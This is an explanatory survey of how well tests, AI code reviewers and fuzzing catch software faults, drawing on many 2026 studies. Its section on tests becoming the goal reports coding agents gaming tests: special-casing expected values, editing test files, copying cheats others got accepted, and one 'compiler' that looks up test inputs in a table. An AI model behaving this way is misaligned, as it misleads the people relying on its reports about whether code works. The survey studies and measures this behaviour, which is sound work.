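Coverage and mutation score do not reveal a wrong oracle. The test that expects 0 even raises the mutation score. If a mutation tool changes `<=` to `<`, the function returns 7 and the test fails, so the tool counts the mutant as detected. The tester then no longer has the clue that led to the fault in the previous section.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied the problem on a larger scale. Five models wrote 233,300 programs, half of them from deliberately vague or defective descriptions, and 73,785 were faulty. In nearly three fifths of the faulty programs, more than a quarter of the tests triggered the fault, so almost any testing would have detected it. The researchers set those programs aside and kept the remaining fault that was hardest to detect for each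 task and model, 6,066 in all. They then drew tests at random from a pool of AI-written tests, keeping those that added coverage, until the selection covered as much as the whole pool.

Test selections with full statement coverage triggered 33% of the faults on average, compared with 39% for branch coverage and 32% for mutation score. But the tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, so they missed more than nine in ten of the faults they triggered. The triggering rates are low partly because the chosen faults were hard. That choice less easily explains the gap between triggering and detection, which is far larger than the gap for Basili and Selby's human testers.

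A more direct way to judge tests is to run them on programs already known to be right or wrong. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects 619 tasks for this purpose, each with several correct and several incorrect fixes for the same bug.

### Better sources for the expected result

For inputs that triggered a fault, Hamidi and colleagues tried having a model write the assertion from the task description without seeing the code. Fault detection rose from about 2% to about 8% on average, and to 29% in the best case, among tests selected by mutation score, but did not change among tests selected by coverage.

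Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, obtained much higher figures in a pilot study with ten real bugs from one Java library. Five models wrote oracles from a plain-language requirement, without the code, and the oracles' verdicts matched the requirement on 66% to 89% of test cases. These percentages cover all test cases, including easy ones, so they are not detection rates. The researchers also wrote each requirement after studying the repair, so it described the behaviour that the original programmer got wrong. A requirement written beforehand might well have left out that behaviour.

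Property tests are another remedy, since they need no expected values. For example, adding an element to the end of a non-empty list must not change the first element. The faulty function breaks this rule because it returns 0 for [7] and 7 for [7, 3]. A property can also be too weak. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy this one.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers properties from function names, comments and documentation, and tests them on many generated inputs. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular Python packages. The researchers checked 50 of the reports by hand and found that 56% described real bugs, and 32% described bugs that were both real and worth reporting. Claude then ranked all the reports, and 86% of the top-scoring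 ones described real bugs.

One report said that a NumPy function sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution with only positive values. NumPy's maintainers accepted a repair, though the agent's own proposed fix was wrong. Another report said that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The property the agent tested was sensible, but only the package's maintainers knew that it did not apply. They replied that the result was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar.

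These results show that AI can find real faults in software that many people have already tested. They include false alarms, which most experiments on test writing leave out, but not the share of faults the agent missed, so they can't be compared directly with the rise from 14% to 25%.

Mutation testing can also guide a model in writing tests. The model writes plausible but wrong versions of a program, then adds tests that these versions fail. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined this with tests aimed at code that no test had reached. It strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in a well-known benchmark, compared with 2% for an earlier AI method. However, the method starts from a correct repair, which determines the right answers. A developer writing new code has no such reference, so the method solves the problem of finding test inputs but not the oracle problem of determining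 the correct outputs.

### Passing patches that are still wrong

The benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents try to fix 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) counts as correct if it passes the tests the developers wrote for their own fix. Those tests may not catch a different, faulty fix, since the developers never had to test for one.

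Yu and colleagues ran their stronger tests on 11,041 patches that the 30 leading agents had written and that had passed the original tests, and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches, which found that 12.75% passed but were wrong, and a study of three agents, which estimated that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

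In one task, the web framework Django has to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but would fail if the password were set as a number. Yu and colleagues summarise the issue as a request to use the environment variable, with no mention of numeric passwords. Whether the 25 patches are wrong therefore depends on whether a reader takes that request to cover numeric passwords.

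Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this objection in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, because they needed reliably labelled patches to show to AI reviewers. They took 60 Django patches that the stronger tests reject and 30 that they accept. When they rechecked the patches, they found that eight of the 60 rejected ones were correct. Seven had failed over details the issue did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and one because the test itself was broken. They also found that three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong on inputs that no test had tried.

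That left 55 wrong patches, and for 32 of them the issue may not require what the failing test checks. An AI model made this judgement, so the figure of 32 is uncertain. If the model was right, at most 23 of the 60 rejected patches are clearly wrong. If the same proportion held for the whole benchmark, about 8% of passing patches would be clearly wrong instead of 20%. The three errors among the accepted patches suggest that the true share is somewhat higher.

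OpenAI audited two such benchmarks and found both tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept incomplete ones. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examines the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Engineers in that audit judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests weak enough to let incomplete solutions pass, while OpenAI's agents put the figure at 4.1%. Benchmarks get more scrutiny than most companies' tests, so the tests in an ordinary project may be no better.

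AI-written patches that pass tests often fail review by project maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

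Half overestimates the share of faulty code, because some of the objections were about style. Others were that the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with the agents of late 2026.

### When passing the tests becomes the goal

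The errors described so far can happen to an agent that is trying to write correct code. Tests become less informative still when passing them is what the agent is working towards. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the score depends on passing tests, correct code and code that merely recognises the tests earn the same reward. In the previous section, two tests of `first` used an empty list and the list 7, 3. This body passes both:

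```
if (length == 0) return 0;
return 7;
```

Programmers call this special-casing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts agents can take in training, such as changing the tests or finding the original fix in leaked project data. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading agents tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

One way to detect such cheating is to include a test that contradicts the specification, because correct code has to fail it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) does this with 20 small Python tasks. It counts an agent as cheating if the agent edits the test file, or if its code passes the contradictory test after the experimenters restore the original file.

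Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the same idea in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent runs. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the faulty test, and agents could report the test instead. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of cases. The rate was 44% when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 94% after the model saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, and the older GPT-4.1's rose from 9% to 86%.

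Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The ranking of companies may depend on the set-up, though. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. These rates show that a single sentence about how the work will be judged can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But they all come from tasks that no program could pass without cheating, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

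A developer can keep some tests hidden from the agent. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests on 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden ones combined features as the specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and a hidden one might join, group and filter them in one query.

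Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones were often much worse. For Claude Code, the gap between the two was 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up the test inputs in a table. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which is probably too harsh, since a gap can also arise when an agent tries and fails to make two features work together. For someone deciding whether to trust the program, the cause matters less than the fact that the visible tests did not reveal the failures.

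Hidden tests stay informative only while the agent learns nothing from them. If a developer passes each hidden failure back to the agent for repair, the agent gradually fits the program to those tests as well, and the developer needs new ones to find out whether the repaired program works.

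## Experiments on AI code reviewers

A team can also ask an AI model to read each change and decide whether to merge it. The model can accept faulty code (a false acceptance) or reject correct code (a false alarm).

### Ninety patches that had passed their tests

Shen and colleagues ran their reviewers on the 90 AI-written Django patches from the previous section, all of which had passed the benchmark's own tests. By the corrected labels, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, listed from largest to smallest, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the issue and the whole Django codebase, and could write and run tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix. Shen and colleagues told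 them to reject a patch only if it failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong share of accepted patches, if one in six is wrong before review | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 12.5% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.1% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 8.8% | 12.0 cents |
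| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 12.2% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 11.6% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 9.7% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 14.3% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 13.8% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 10.3% | 0.8 cents |

More effort reduced false acceptances in all three models. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, of which 12 were correct and six were wrong. Its rate of false alarms was low partly because it approved some patches by default, with hardly any checking.

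About one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones, so 600 such patches would include about 100 wrong ones and 500 correct ones. Opus at high effort would accept about 45 of the wrong patches and 471 of the correct ones, and send back the other 29 correct ones. About one in eleven accepted patches would still be wrong, roughly half the share before review. That is good value for 12 cents a patch, but the review is too weak for a team that merges whatever the reviewer approves.

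Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review every change before it is accepted, and Zhang is part of the same project. The results don't favor such a tool, and the team publicly registered its plan for the Opus reviews before running them. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, also wrote the analysis scripts, drafted the paper and judged which labels were doubtful.

### Defects that reviewers described and let pass

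In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Opus at high effort noticed the defect in 36 of the 55 wrong patches (65%). It rejected 22 of those 36 because of the defect but accepted the other 14. A team that reads the comments as well as the verdict can catch faults it would otherwise merge.

The reviewers may have approved these patches because they thought the issue did not require the behaviour in question. They could be right, since the label is arguable for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong. On the other 23, the false acceptance rate ranges from 35% for Opus at high effort to 74% for Haiku at low effort. But if the 32 patches are correct, every rejection of one of them is a false alarm, and Opus at high effort rejected 15. Among the 600 patches above, the share of wrong ones would then fall from 7% before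 review to 3% after it, and about two thirds of the rejections would be mistaken instead of one third. The total number of errors would hardly change, at about 70 instead of 74.

AI reviewers look better in experiments that judge their comments instead of their verdicts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. A reviewer succeeded if one of its five top-ranked comments described the bug. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 72% of the bugs, and Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, on 48%. The 72% is close to the 65% that Opus 5.5 noticed in the Django patches. Opus 5 found about 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64% of those they had missed.

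Every change in that experiment contained a bug, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on changes from a large company's private code, which the models could not have seen in training. Many of the bugs in the private code could be confirmed only with knowledge of the rest of the project.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reported a less favourable result, with the best reviewers finding about a third of the known defects, though most of the systems it tested could not run code. It rated comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful 78% of the time, but the tool found only 8% of the known defects. Developers who like a reviewer's comments may therefore overestimate how many defects it catches.

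### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that AI reviewers mostly made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct programs. They gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked whether each program met the task description. The models could not run any code. On HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to propose a repair as well. Its false acceptances fell from 2% to zero as these requirements were added. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejections of correct programs rose less, from 26% to 36%.

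Asking these reviewers for more explanation mainly made them stricter, not more accurate. Nearly half of the mistaken rejections were for a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were for not meeting a requirement that the description never mentioned.

Several differences may explain why Shen and colleagues saw so few false alarms and so many false acceptances. Their models were newer than Jin and Chen's and could run code, and 216 of their 232 rejecting reviews gave either a concrete input with its result or a command the reviewer had run. Of the 27 false alarms, 18 described a real defect that Django's official fix also has, and only one described a defect that does not occur. Their wrong patches were also harder to recognise because all of them had passed the ordinary tests, whereas most of Jin and Chen's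 faulty programs contained a simple inserted mistake in a short function.

A single sentence of instructions can shift the balance between missed faults and false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 that had passed their visible tests. When Dong told it to look for what those tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by about 12 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance.

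### When reviewers share a mistake

The largest data set on shared mistakes is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

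After adjustment for accuracy and other features, this agreement was only two percentage points higher for models from the same company on the first leaderboard, and seven points higher on the second. A team that picks its reviewer from another company may therefore avoid only a small part of the overlap. The study also had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. A judge using this method accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The percentages do not apply to code, because a program can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

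In a small comparison from the Django reviews, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They accepted 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Merging only patches that both approve would lower the false acceptance rate from 47% with Opus alone to 38%, rather than the 24% expected if their mistakes were independent. The patch explained far more of the variation in verdicts than the model and effort level did, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some cases are hard for everyone.

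Asking the same model again may add even less. Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort and changed none of its verdicts. With so few repeats, the true share of verdicts that would change could still be as high as 16%.

Remembering the official fix from training did not help Opus either. Shen and colleagues gave it only the text of each of 67 issues, and it reproduced every new line of the official fix for 38 of them. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for those 38 issues and 31% for issues it remembered only partly. It may have accepted wrong patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the issues it remembered best may also have been harder to review.

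Reviewers can also agree on false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to argue against the finding, that unanimously confirmed a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A single test that ran the code showed that the flaw did not exist.

### A different reviewer or a better one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviews by one model with one review each by two models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%).

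But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two, so the mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. A fair comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which found 76 of the 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 in a single review, so the pair would have found about 96 if their misses had been unrelated.

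The records behind these figures have gaps, most of which Song discloses after an audit. The original output of Claude's reviews no longer exists. In one run of another condition, nearly all the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song excluded that run. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run. The errors were described in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the automatic matching may have missed some of the errors Claude found. On the ten code modules, Claude reviewing its own work scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms.

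Dong's experiment used only code and ran into a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 110 faulty programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 correct ones. It caught 11% of the faulty programs in one reading. When it read each program eight times, and one serious objection was enough to flag a program, it caught 30% of the faulty programs but also flagged 16% of the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is made by the same company as Haiku, caught only about 4% of the faulty programs and flagged 3% of the correct ones.

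Sonnet often mentioned a problem without calling it serious, so this result is weaker support for using another company's model than it looks. If every comment counts, Sonnet caught 59% of the faulty programs and flagged 34% of the correct ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught 35% and flagged 19%. Sonnet also ran with a setting that made its eight readings nearly identical, so repetition could hardly help it. Neither experiment separates the benefit of using a different model from differences in ability or strictness. A team choosing a reviewer would do better to test the candidates on its own past bugs than to choose by company.

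### A model reviewing its own code

Models can detect many of the faults in their own code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models for security-sensitive code and used an automated solver to prove that some of it was vulnerable by finding inputs that trigger the faults. They then gave each model its own vulnerable programs and asked it to look for security problems. The models flagged 70 of the 89 programs (79%) as vulnerable. Detection rates ranged from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large.

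So missing knowledge was not the main cause of these faults, and a review by the same model can be worth doing. However, Blain and Noiseux included no safe programs, so a model that labeled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. Many of the faults were integer overflows, a well-documented type that includes the midpoint fault. The models were older, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the analysis tool.

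Agents do much worse when nobody tells them what kind of problem to look for. For *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real changes that had each introduced a fault, which was typically fixed about three months later. One change made the testing tool pytest use a standard marker file to recognise isolated Python installations, whose tests it skips. Installations made with the package manager conda lack that file, so pytest started running tests from other people's packages.

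Eleven models attempted the original tasks without any hint of the later fault. On average, they completed 61% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the fault in only 15% of cases, with a range from 6% to 25%. Adding popular code-review instructions did not raise the 15% figure. Asking the agents to anticipate problems raised the figure for Claude Opus 5 by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. The human developers had also missed all these faults, so the faults are harder to spot than average.

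There is less evidence that models go easy on their own work out of preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarizes the research as showing a real but small and uneven effect that comes largely from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by the Chinese model DeepSeek 75% of the time, but Google's Gemini and DeepSeek itself also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of Claude's preference was for code with documentation, and the preference disappeared when both solutions had the same style. A reviewer model from another company may well have the same preference.

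All these detection rates assume accidental faults, or imitations of them, and not an author that tries to deceive the reviewer.

### What the reviewer compares the code with

Zietsman argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check code against itself, because it doesn't have the intended behavior to compare against. Using a model from another company doesn't solve this, since that model has different knowledge but still lacks the specification.

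The argument is too strong if taken literally. In Zietsman's own first experiment, Claude found all five textbook faults, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every review without a specification. The models in Blain and Noiseux's experiment needed no specification to recognise an overflow. General knowledge of what programs should do can serve as a specification when the code breaks a widely known rule. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with or without the original request.

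The argument holds better for rules that few people write about. One of Zietsman's functions estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between two known points, although the bond market's convention is a logarithmic curve. Claude approved it in all five reviews and instead flagged that the input might not be sorted. Executable examples of the correct behaviour caught this fault and every other one in the experiments. But Zietsman wrote those examples knowing where the faults were, and a team writing them in advance would miss some cases.

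A plain-language specification is not enough to make a reviewer reliable. Shen and colleagues' reviewers had the issue text and still accepted about half of the wrong patches, and Jin and Chen's had a full description and rejected many correct programs. Sometimes the description does not settle what the right result is. Three models in Dong's experiment all missed 57 of the faulty programs, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these had this problem. Reviewers can still be useful in such cases by pointing out the ambiguity. With more models and more readings, 43 of the 68 programs whose descriptions both raters considered unclear were flagged by at least one review.

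A reviewer's results also depend on how clearly its task is set out. In another of Dong's experiments, each program was one step in solving a scientific problem. When the instructions began with the whole problem, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 69% of the correct programs over eight readings, sometimes because a program did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions focused on the step, it flagged 36% of the correct programs, but it also caught fewer of the faulty ones, 73% instead of 88%.

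Patel and colleagues' agents improved most when they were told exactly what could go wrong. They resolved 91% of the cases when given a description of the fault that later turned up in use, but a team reviewing new code does not have such a description yet.

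## What fuzzing and AI bug hunting found in software already in use

In these experiments, researchers knew most of the faults in advance, so they could count the ones that testers and reviewers missed. Nobody knows how many faults remain in a program that has passed its checks and gone into use. But when a new kind of check finds faults in such a program, the earlier checks must have missed at least that many. Fuzzing has provided such counts for about ten years, and in 2026 AI models began to provide much larger ones. Nearly all of these counts concern vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit, for example to take over a user's computer. People wrote most of this code before coding agents existed, so the counts also show how well the earlier methods worked, which is the standard AI-written software now has to match.

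### How a fuzzer gets deep into a program

An image viewer might reject any file that does not begin with the four characters GIF8, and have a bug in the code that runs after that check. A fuzzer that generated files entirely at random would pass the check about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer passes it much sooner because it can build on files that get partway through.

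Before the fuzzer starts, a compiler adds instructions to the program that record which branches each run takes. The fuzzer picks a file from its collection, makes a small change, such as replacing one character, and runs the program on the result. If the run takes a branch that no earlier run took, the fuzzer adds the new file to its collection. Otherwise it discards the file. It then repeats the process. If the program compares the four characters one at a time, a file that begins with G reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and can find the I by changing that file further. With a four-character file, each step needs the right position and the right one of 256 values, a chance of one in 1,024, so all four steps take about 4,000 attempts. If the program compares all four characters at once, a partly correct file reaches no new branch, and the fuzzer needs either luck or some extra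 technique.

A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a program has gone wrong. Crashes are not always enough, because a program that writes past the end of a list may damage its own memory and keep running. Fuzzers therefore usually run programs with sanitizers, which insert extra checks into the code (Böhme and Cadar, 2020, *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections*) that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it should not. But a picture viewer that shows every picture upside down breaks no rule about memory, so the fuzzer reports nothing. Fuzzers are therefore much better at finding crashes than wrong answers, unless they also have a property or a second program to check against, as fuzzers for compilers often do.

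Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By May 2025 it had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*. The project's own description, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gave totals of 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs for August 2023. The service therefore helped find roughly 670 bugs a month between those two dates, up from about 450 a month between its start in December 2016 and August 2023. There is no sign that it is running out of bugs to find, though programmers keep adding code and the service keeps reaching parts of programs it could not test before.

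A fuzzer reaches a part of a program through a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the generated input to a particular function. People used to write all of these targets. The Hacker News (2024) reported that targets written by AI had let OSS-Fuzz reach another 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects. One of these targets exposed a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

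### What the next vulnerability costs

*Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same vulnerabilities in half the time. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five new vulnerabilities, finding the next five takes another hundredfold increase.

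The likely reason is that some faults are far rarer than others, which also explains Butler and Finelli's long waiting times. Suppose a program has three faults, which the fuzzer triggers once in a million, once in ten million and once in a hundred million inputs. With ten times as many machines, the fuzzer would find the first fault ten times faster, but it would add only one new fault to the list in the same time.

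Böhme and Falk estimated the results for larger numbers of machines by rescaling their recordings, without running that many machines. They treated two hours on one machine as one hour on two, and assumed that the machines would share every useful input immediately. Real machines would do worse, so the number needed is probably higher than they estimated.

The curve describes one fuzzer using one search method. Once that fuzzer rarely finds new faults, those that remain are hard for it to find, but in Littlewood and Miller's terms they may be easy for a different method.

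### Faults that fuzzers had missed for years

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the latest versions of many open-source projects on an isolated computer. The model had ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. Fuzzers had already run on some of the projects for millions of CPU hours. The model found more than 500 vulnerabilities, some decades old, that people confirmed were real and of high severity.

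One bug was in OpenSC, a program for reading smart cards. After fuzzing and then reading the code both failed, the model searched for `strcat`, a C function that appends one text to another without checking whether there is room. It found several calls in a row that could write past the end of the available memory. Existing fuzzers had rarely executed that line because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold. In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the model read the change history, found a fix for a security problem, and looked for other places where the same problem remained.

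A third fault was in CGIF, a library for GIF pictures, which was written on the assumption that compressing a picture never makes it larger. Its compression method keeps a table of repeated patterns and inserts a reset marker whenever the table is full, so a picture that fills the table can come out larger than it went in and overflow the space set aside for it. Carlini and colleagues point out that this fault could survive tests with 100% line and branch coverage. Triggering it takes a particular sequence of otherwise ordinary operations, and a coverage-guided fuzzer gets little sign that it is getting closer to that sequence.

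The search was limited to memory errors, because a crash or a sanitizer can confirm them. The figure of 500 therefore excludes errors that leave the program running, which are much harder to check. Fuzzing has a similar limit, but the models can also find other kinds of errors. Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic has since made public are still memory errors, but others would let an encryption library accept forged certificates or let someone log in to a chat server without a password.

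### From 22 to 271 in Firefox

Anthropic next had Opus 4.6 look for vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox, because it is complex and among the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. The model reported its first vulnerability after twenty minutes. By the time people had checked and submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 files, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of the findings as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity.

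Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. With it, Mozilla directs a model to one file, tells the model that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case that triggers the bug. Earlier trials with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms, because those models only read the code. Running a test case shows whether a reported memory error is real. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, had found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

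Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of them, and Mozilla had found about 37 with older methods such as fuzzing.

One fault was 15 years old and another was 20. A third resembles the midpoint fault described at the beginning. Firefox stored a measurement of HTML tables in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535. A table with a special setting and more than 65,535 rows bypassed the safeguard against larger values. Fuzzers had missed this fault for years, even though the test case is tiny.

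Mozilla gives a high rating to memory errors that look exploitable with enough effort, even if no one has shown a working attack. An attacker usually has to combine several such errors to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Ben Asher and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn its own findings into attacks. It succeeded with two, and only with some of the browser's protections switched off.

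### The scan of a thousand projects

Most open-source projects don't have a large professional team like Firefox's. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May. By then, the model had reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the ones they checked to be real, and 62.4% to be both real and high or critical.

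The table compares the totals for May and November. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reproduces the May totals in full. The November totals come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include findings by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
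| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated others on the company's own list. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so the November total of reports was lower than the October total. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to the projects without an outside check, and some of those may be false alarms.

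The 94% includes faults that somebody had already reported and faults that a project will not repair, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings rated by both Claude and the projects' maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after a project. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Of the five findings sent to the maintainer of the download tool curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and agrees that the models are very useful for finding them.

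Even if only half of the 6,009 faults are serious, that is about 3,000 serious faults in software that many companies depend on. The outside firms have checked only a sixth of the list.

### More faults than anyone thought, or a better way to find them

These numbers may mean that testing and review left far more faults behind than people believed. Schneier (2026) called the Firefox figure extraordinary in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The steady 20 or 30 security fixes a month before 2026 mostly reflected how many faults the available methods could find, though they could have been taken as a sign that few old faults remained. Smaller projects have probably been worse off, because they have fewer reviewers and less fuzzing.

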